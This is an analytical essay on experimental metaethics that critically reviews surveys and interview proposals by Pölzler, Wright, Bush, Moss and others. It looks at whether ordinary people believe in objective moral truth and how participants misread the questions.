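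Fisher's experiments also give a reason to doubt that as many as 40 percent of participants read the scale backwards. Backwards readers' answers would have canceled out much of any shift among the others, and Fisher and colleagues did find a shift. But participants could have produced that shift without thinking of mind-independence. People who have just been arguing to win might be more inclined to think that a question has an answer one can prove.

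### Putting the alternatives side by side

Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, take the 57-person study seriously but think a better question avoids the problem. The confusion doesn't surprise them, since philosophers have also understood objectivity in several ways. They put an objectivist answer next to two alternatives so that participants can tell from the contrast what "objective truth" means.

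They asked about three things that objectivists think morality allows: progress, knowledge and error. The question about progress asked whether answers to a question can get better over long periods of time, with these options:

- there can be progress toward discovering the objective truth
- there can be progress, but only from the perspective of particular cultures or individuals
- there cannot be progress

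The questions about knowledge and error had the same structure. For example, participants could answer that people make moral errors by failing to grasp the objective truth, that they make them by failing to grasp their own or their culture's beliefs, or that people can't make moral errors. These options are an improvement because relativists can also believe in moral progress and moral mistakes, and the new options let them say so.

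In Study 1, Pölzler and colleagues analyzed answers from 409 people on Mechanical Turk, nearly all of them American. One group answered questions about morality, social conventions, personal preferences and science in general. The other answered questions about 18 specific statements, such as "Abortion is morally permissible" and "Classical music is the best kind of music". In Study 2, the researchers gave almost the same questions to 99 philosophers and philosophy students, who were more likely to understand them. They asked these participants to set their philosophical theories aside and report the commitments that guide them in ordinary life, and they added an "other" option. The table shows how often each group chose the objectivist answer, with ranges covering the questions about progress, knowledge and error.

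| Subject | Public, in general | Public, specific statements | Philosophers, in general | Philosophers, specific statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 45–48% | 28–34% | 42–51% | 30–34% |
| Social conventions | 48–54% | 28–33% | 26–40% | 19–21% |
| Personal preferences | 43–50% | 23–25% | 29–33% | 15–17% |
| Science | 78–84% | 46–68% | 77–87% | 79–90% |

Pölzler and colleagues conclude that most people don't believe in objective moral progress, knowledge or error. They acknowledge that some members of the public may have misunderstood the questions. But the public clearly distinguished science from morality, so they weren't answering at random, and their answers about morality were very close to the philosophers'. If widespread misunderstanding had distorted the public's answers, the two groups might have differed more.

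The contrast between the options probably prevents the most drastic misreading. A participant who thinks "objective" means "different for everyone" will see that the second option already has that meaning. It is less clear that the contrast rules out the epistemic reading, in which "the objective truth" means an answer that experts can prove. Someone who reads it that way will choose that option for chemistry and avoid it for abortion, just as a relativist about abortion who understood the question would. Science differs from morality both in how easily people can settle disputes and in whether its truths depend on minds, so we can't tell from the gap between 80 percent and 46 percent which difference participants had in mind.

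The answers about personal preferences are a stronger sign of misreading, though Pölzler and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. About half of the public chose the objectivist answer for preferences in general. It is hard to believe that so many people think there is an objective truth about which music is best, and the share fell to about a quarter when the questions named specific tastes. Some participants may have thought that what a person likes is an objective fact, which is true but irrelevant. Nearly a third of the philosophers' answers about preferences in general were also objectivist, and one philosopher commented, "I don't know what counts as personal preferences". If this wording misled people about preferences, the wording about morality in general may also have misled some of them, and the true share of moral objectivists could be lower than 45 percent.

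Some answers about science point to misreading in the opposite direction. The three scientific statements were that the earth is flat, that Boston is farther north than Miami, and that the chemical formula for water is H2O. In more than half of their answers, members of the public denied that a person could be objectively mistaken about these, while the philosophers gave objectivist answers about the same statements at least 79 percent of the time. Pölzler and colleagues suggest that many people may really be non-objectivists about science, since other studies have found the same thing with different measures. But one of those measures, the disagreement task, seems to produce such answers when people are unsure or are thinking of different cases.

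Members of the public may have said that no error was possible because the answers were too obvious to get wrong, or that no progress was possible because science had already settled the matter. They may also have been tired, because they had to answer 54 questions for 80 cents. Pölzler and colleagues removed people who finished very fast or failed attention checks, but tired participants can pass both tests. Participants choosing at random among three options would give an objectivist answer a third of the time, which is close to the public's rate of objectivist answers for specific moral statements.

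Another part of the survey asked participants to sort the statements into morality, convention, preference and science. Ninety-two percent of the public put the formula for water under science, but only 71 percent did so for "The earth is flat", and 20 percent called it a matter of personal preference. These people can hardly have thought that the earth's shape depends on anyone's preferences. They may have meant that people choose to believe the earth is flat. If so, they were describing the people who hold the belief, while the researchers were asking about the claim itself.

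Philosophical training helped but did not remove every confusion. One participant in Study 2 objected to the phrase "objective truth" and preferred "a truth that we as a society objectively agree upon", which makes objectivity a matter of convention. Another said that nobody could know whether the golden rule is good because "this claim seems false to me", which answers a question about whether moral knowledge is possible with a first-order moral opinion. Few of the philosophers chose "other", so these two comments can't show how common such readings were.

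The public and the philosophers gave similar answers about morality but quite different ones about conventions and, for specific statements, about science, so the close match on morality is less reassuring than it first appears. Misreadings that raise the number of objectivist answers could have roughly balanced others that lower it. A more direct test would show people the three options and then ask what "the objective truth" means in them. This would answer the objection that Bush and Moss tested the word out of context and show whether the contrast works as Pölzler and colleagues expect.

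### Judgments of beauty

Researchers have asked similar questions about beauty. In *Expressivist to the core*, Rabb, Han and colleagues (2020) start from the puzzle that people generally call judgments of beauty subjective, yet argue about them and rely on critics they trust. They conclude that people's subjectivism about beauty is stable and robust. In *Measuring metaaesthetics*, Moss and Bush (2021) reply that the study neither describes the philosophical positions accurately nor ensures that participants understand them. Even the study's title pairs two views that philosophers usually keep apart. Subjectivists think that "this painting is beautiful" can be true, while expressivists, like noncognitivists about morality, deny that it can be true or false.

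This dispute also matters for research on morality, because Goodwin and Darley, like Pölzler and colleagues, compared moral claims with claims about taste, which they used as an example of something people don't consider objective. If people misread questions about taste as well, a moral claim can score close to a claim about music even when people don't consider the two equally objective.

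## Whether clearer questions can reveal what people believe

If better wording can't prevent misreadings, as Bush and Moss argue, researchers could instead teach people the relevant distinctions first. Pölzler and Wright (2019) did this in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, and their survey is the most thorough attempt to address the flaws that Pölzler had listed.

### Teaching the distinction before asking

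Participants read an explanation of the difference between first-order moral judgments, labelled "normative" in the survey, and metaethical claims. They then answered a question about it and sorted 14 sentences, such as "Eating meat is morally wrong" and "Gaining moral knowledge requires careful rational reflection". Anyone who made a mistake reread the explanation and tried again.

Five tasks were about morality in general. Participants chose a theory of morality, a metaphor for moral facts (such as discoveries, cultural inventions or illusions) and the thing that morality most resembles. They also said whether moral sentences can be true or false, and interpreted a disagreement between two people. Two other tasks asked about specific claims, such as that men who violently punish their children are cruel. Participants saw only the claims they had classified as moral.

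The new disagreement task had up to three steps. It began with two people from the same culture who disagree about exactly the same situation. Participants who said that one was right and the other wrong then considered two people from different cultures, each of whom agreed with the majority at home. Those who now said that both were right counted as cultural relativists. The rest considered two people to whom God had given different commands, which picked out participants who think morality depends on God. (Pölzler and Wright count these participants as objectivists, because they define objective moral facts as independent of every mind except God's.)

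If the researchers had stopped after the first step, as many earlier studies did, they would have classified 40 percent of answers about specific claims as objectivist instead of 11 percent. Many of the people whom earlier surveys counted as objectivists may therefore have been cultural relativists.

Pölzler and Wright surveyed 172 people, 98 on Mechanical Turk and 74 at the College of Charleston. They excluded 55 for failing attention checks, finishing too fast, doing badly on the comprehension checks or giving irrelevant explanations, some of them copied from Wikipedia. On their first try, 97 percent of the remaining 117 correctly answered the question about the explanation, but only 69 percent of the online participants and 35 percent of the students sorted every sentence correctly. Participants corrected most of their sorting mistakes on the second try. These figures overstate how well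 people in general would do, because the researchers had removed some of those who did worst.

The sorting exercise also tests only part of what participants needed to understand. Someone can tell a moral judgment from a claim about morality without grasping what it means for a moral fact to be independent of what anyone thinks. Pölzler and Wright later asked participants what each task had been about. For the general disagreement task, which the researchers consider one of their two most important, 29 percent answered incorrectly.

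### A majority against objectivism

Participants gave anti-realist answers to 77 percent of the general questions and 88 to 89 percent of the specific ones. Half of them were consistent anti-realists, meaning they gave such answers to every general question and at least 90 percent of the specific ones. Nobody was a consistent objectivist. Pölzler and Wright conclude that most participants denied objective truth about most or all moral issues. They call the most common pattern "anti-realist pluralism", because many participants seemed to think that moral truth depends on both their own beliefs and their culture's.

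These totals are hard to interpret because the tasks offered more anti-realist options than objectivist ones. In the theory task, two of the six options were objectivist, so people choosing at random would have given anti-realist answers 67 percent of the time, and the actual figure was 68 percent. Participants weren't choosing at random, since the share choosing each option ranged from 4 to 30 percent instead of staying near 17 percent. But people with no leaning for or against objectivism could have produced the same total.

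The disagreement task was even more lopsided. To count as an objectivist, a participant had to say at least twice in a row that one person was right and the other wrong. Someone choosing at random among four answers each time would do that about once in 16 tries. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge the imbalance but think it is hard to avoid, because anti-realism has more varieties that researchers need to separate in a survey. They also report that in another study using their disagreement tasks, people gave mostly objectivist answers about science and mostly anti-realist answers about conventions and preferences. This is good evidence that the design doesn't force people to give anti-realist answers.

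It is less clear which kind of anti-realism participants accepted, if any. The theory task and the comparison task offered the same six positions in different words, and the same 117 people chose quite differently in the two tasks.

| Position | Theory task | Comparison task | What the comparison task likened morality to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks | 20% | 10% | Science or mathematics |
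| Moral facts depend on God's will | 12% | 11% | Religion |
| Moral facts depend on the culture | 27% | 46% | Social conventions |
| Moral facts depend on the individual | 7% | 28% | Personal taste |
| Moral claims aim at facts that don't exist | 4% | 3% | Superstition |
| Moral claims only express feelings or attitudes | 30% | 3% | Exclamations such as "Yeah!" |

Noncognitivism fell from the most popular position to one of the two least popular when the researchers compared moral claims to exclamations. At least a quarter of participants must have abandoned it between the two tasks. They may have misunderstood one of the descriptions, or they may have had no settled view and chosen whichever sounded best.

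The written explanations don't settle what participants believe. Pölzler and Wright quote a participant who wrote that "senses of morality come from several sources such as culture/society". They take this as support for anti-realist pluralism, but the participant could just as well be describing where people get their moral beliefs, and an objectivist could agree with that description.

Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that they couldn't establish what participants meant by moral "truth". In a pilot study, they tried to find out whether people meant correspondence with facts, coherence among beliefs, or just a restatement of their own moral commitments. Participants' explanations revealed "serious misunderstandings" of the question, so in the main survey Pölzler and Wright only nudged people toward the first meaning. They accept that if some participants had another meaning in mind, those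 participants' answers don't show that they are anti-realists.

### Whether training creates the view it measures

Bush and Moss call training studies promising but see a serious drawback. Even if the teaching works perfectly, giving people philosophical concepts may reveal what they would think if they began to study philosophy, rather than what they already think, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

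Pölzler and Wright reply that some teaching may be unavoidable. Without it, people easily mistake the questions for ordinary moral ones. The issue is also so abstract that people may have no definite intuitions about objectivity until they reflect and learn. In defending the method this way, Pölzler and Wright concede much of the objection, because an intuition that first forms during a 45-minute survey can't be evidence of how the participant thought about morality beforehand.

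Pölzler and Wright argue that their participants did have definite intuitions, because the participants' explanations roughly matched their answers and they gave mostly anti-realist answers even about the claims they agreed with most strongly. In later research, the answers stayed mostly anti-realist when the researchers removed the explanations attached to the answer options in the disagreement task. This suggests that the wording of those explanations didn't produce the anti-realist majority, but people could still have formed their views while answering. Researchers could investigate this by giving each group a different but equally accurate lesson. If the groups then gave different answers, the lessons would be shaping their views.

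### Interviews

Moss proposes semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares some questions but can follow up on whatever the participant says. The interviewer might ask for an example of a moral disagreement, then ask how the participant would respond to it and why. If the participant says that neither side is mistaken, the interviewer can ask what she means by "mistaken". The participant can also object to the question, and at the end she can say whether the interviewer has understood her.

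The philosopher Antti Kauppinen suggested a more demanding kind of conversation, in which philosophers point out problems in people's answers until those people reach a considered view. Moss rejects this because he wants to know how people think now, even if their thinking is confused. He and Bush worry about training for much the same reason.

Interviews also have drawbacks. Follow-up questions can suggest ideas to people, especially those who have never thought about the subject, so interviews may create views just as training can. Very open questions avoid this but often produce answers that have nothing to do with metaethics. Since each conversation is different, researchers can't easily compare people or calculate percentages. They also have to interpret what people meant, and Moss concedes that others may reasonably disagree with their interpretations. His remedy is to publish long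 quotations in context so that readers can judge for themselves.

Interviews are probably better than surveys for finding out what one person means, but worse for finding out how common a view is. Researchers could use interviews to learn how people interpret a question, then write survey options that separate those interpretations. When Moss made his proposal in 2017, he knew of no published research that had used such interviews to study ordinary people's metaethics.

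### Having no view to report

Interviewers may also find that a person has no settled position, conscious or implied. Moss distinguishes this indeterminacy, which Michael Gill suggested in 2009, from two other possibilities that philosophers have raised. A person's views may vary between issues, as metaethical pluralists think. They may also be inconsistent about a single issue, as Don Loeb suggested in 2008, so that someone believes both that murder is wrong whatever anyone thinks and that whether it is wrong is ultimately up to the individual.

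Most surveys can show only how answers vary from one issue to another, because they include one question about each moral claim and require an answer. Goodwin and Darley asked two questions about each claim in their first experiments, and in more than 10 percent of the pairs of answers about ethics, one answer was objectivist and the other relativist. Moss points out that this could be due to inconsistency, confusion or a misreading of one of the questions.

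Bush's doctoral dissertation at Cornell, *Schrödinger's Categories* (2023), is about the indeterminacy of ordinary people's metaethics. He explained the idea in a Clearer Thinking podcast episode, *Mapping metaethics* (2023). Gill's paper was a "massive influence" on him. Gill argues that philosophers on each side begin with examples of moral talk that fit their own theory and then explain away the rest. Gill proposes instead that people sometimes speak as objectivists, sometimes as anti-realists, and sometimes with no commitment either way. Bush goes further and suspects that most people hold none of these positions.

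Bush illustrates this with two friends planning a barbecue. One worries that it will rain, and the other says that it either will or won't, so they should take the chance. Physicists disagree about whether quantum mechanics describes many branching worlds or a single world with random outcomes, but asking which interpretation the friends are committed to would be absurd, because nothing in their conversation depends on it. He thinks that "murder is wrong" may be similarly neutral between metaethical theories.

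The analogy shows that people can talk sensibly about a subject without having a theory of it. But moral talk may commit people to more than talk about the weather does, since people often argue about moral questions as if one side must be wrong. Moss replies that telling someone "you're wrong" needn't involve a belief in objective truth. Relativists can say it to members of their own community, and others may say it only to persuade.

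In the same interview, Bush cites one survey in which noncognitivism was the most common response and another in which most people favored some kind of relativism. He says that the research is hard to interpret, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting it. He is arguing against philosophers who assume that people nearly always mean to state objective moral facts. If the surveys are reliable, they count against that assumption, and if they aren't, the philosophers still need evidence for it.

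Later he relies more heavily on survey answers. When the host, Spencer Greenberg, suggests that people experience their moral feelings as reflecting something beyond their own psychology, Bush answers that many survey participants "at least appear" to report being relativists or other anti-realists. He infers that people can easily lack the feeling Greenberg describes. This is harder to reconcile with his critique, because he is treating the answers as some evidence of what people think.

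Bush's evidence that people misread the questions also can't establish indeterminacy. Someone who thinks "objective" means "unbiased" will misread a question about objective truth, but may still believe that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Someone else may understand the question and realize that she has never had a view about it. To show that people have no view, researchers would need participants who have been shown to understand a question but still answer differently each time it is rephrased, or who say that they hold none of the positions. Pölzler and Wright's participants did change their answers between tasks, but it is unclear whether they understood the questions.

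Even these participants might have an implied position. English speakers reliably put adjectives in a certain order ("a big red car") although few could state the rule, and moral thinking might follow similar unstated rules. David Brink defended the presumptive argument in this way in 1989, long before the surveys began. He was concerned with what moral thought and practice presuppose, and people can presuppose something they would deny if asked. His appeal to common sense, he wrote, was "not a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll".

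This defense keeps poll results from counting against the argument, but the argument still depends on a claim about how people think. Pölzler and Wright complain that Brink says little about how to identify these presuppositions and that objectivists have offered only a few contested thought experiments as evidence. They add that early attempts to measure more implicit intuitions also point toward anti-realism.

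Brink's defense also makes everyday moral talk the natural place to look for evidence, and Bush wants researchers to study it. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he complains that philosophers analyze "toy" sentences such as "murder is wrong", which no actual person has said to anyone. He would rather collect large amounts of real moral language from social media and speeches. This would avoid the artificial setting of a paid online survey, but researchers couldn't ask the speakers what they meant. Moss notes that one philosopher has suggested nearly all moral talk may fit opposing metaethical theories equally well, in which case researchers couldn't use more data of this kind to decide between them.

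### Answers as signals of tolerance

People might also give metaethical answers for social reasons. Moss and colleagues, including Bush, propose that saying "you can both be right" signals tolerance of disagreement, while saying that only one side can be right signals intolerance and commitment. This would explain why the same person sounds relativist about one issue and objectivist about another, since tolerance makes a good impression in some situations and a bad one in others.

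The first three of their five studies tested how people judge others who give such answers. In Study 1, 210 participants evaluated a man called John, who had said either that a moral disagreement can have at most one correct answer or that each side can be correct by its own standards. They rated the relativist John as more tolerant and empathic, of better moral character, and more desirable as a friend or colleague. In Study 2, 200 participants evaluated both kinds of respondent. The results were similar, except that participants considered the objectivist more serious about morality.

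Study 3 used 44 specific issues, and its 440 participants learned whether each respondent agreed with them. Relativists seemed more tolerant in either case. But participants rated relativists' moral character higher only when the respondent disagreed with them, and favored objectivists when the respondent agreed. This preference for objectivists who agreed was strongest on incest, racial discrimination and shooting into a crowd, although the researchers warn against reading much into differences between single issues.

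The last two studies tested whether people adjust their own answers. In Study 4, 352 participants gave their honest answer about an issue, then the answers that would impress someone who agreed with them and someone who disagreed. They chose relativism more often for the person who disagreed. Sixty-seven percent thought appearing tolerant would matter more to this person than appearing committed, compared with 21 percent for the person who agreed.

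In Study 5, the researchers removed the instruction to make a good impression and told some of the 1,094 participants that a future participant who agreed or disagreed with them would see and evaluate their answers. This made no detectable difference to how often they chose relativism, though the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of ten percentage points.

Moss and colleagues suggest that participants may not have cared what an anonymous stranger thought, or may have avoided appearing to seek approval. They think reputation probably has some influence, but accept that a lack of influence would undermine their broader theory. Study 4 shows that people know which answer makes a good impression. Study 5 directly tested whether they act on that knowledge unprompted and found no evidence that they do.

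All five studies used versions of the disagreement task that Bush and Moss had criticized. Moss and colleagues say the criticism matters less when participants are reacting to someone else's answer. This is reasonable for the first three studies, because a remark can make someone seem tolerant even if listeners don't understand it as a philosopher would. The defense is weaker for Studies 4 and 5, which recorded participants' own answers, although the signaling theory doesn't require people to understand the philosophy behind those answers.

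The results of a comprehension check depend heavily on what it asks. In Study 1, 95 percent of participants could identify which of two options matched John's view. In an additional study, the researchers repeated Study 2 but had each respondent state explicitly that his view applied to all moral issues. Even so, 42 percent of participants thought at least one of the two respondents meant only some issues. The ratings followed the same pattern when the researchers excluded these participants.
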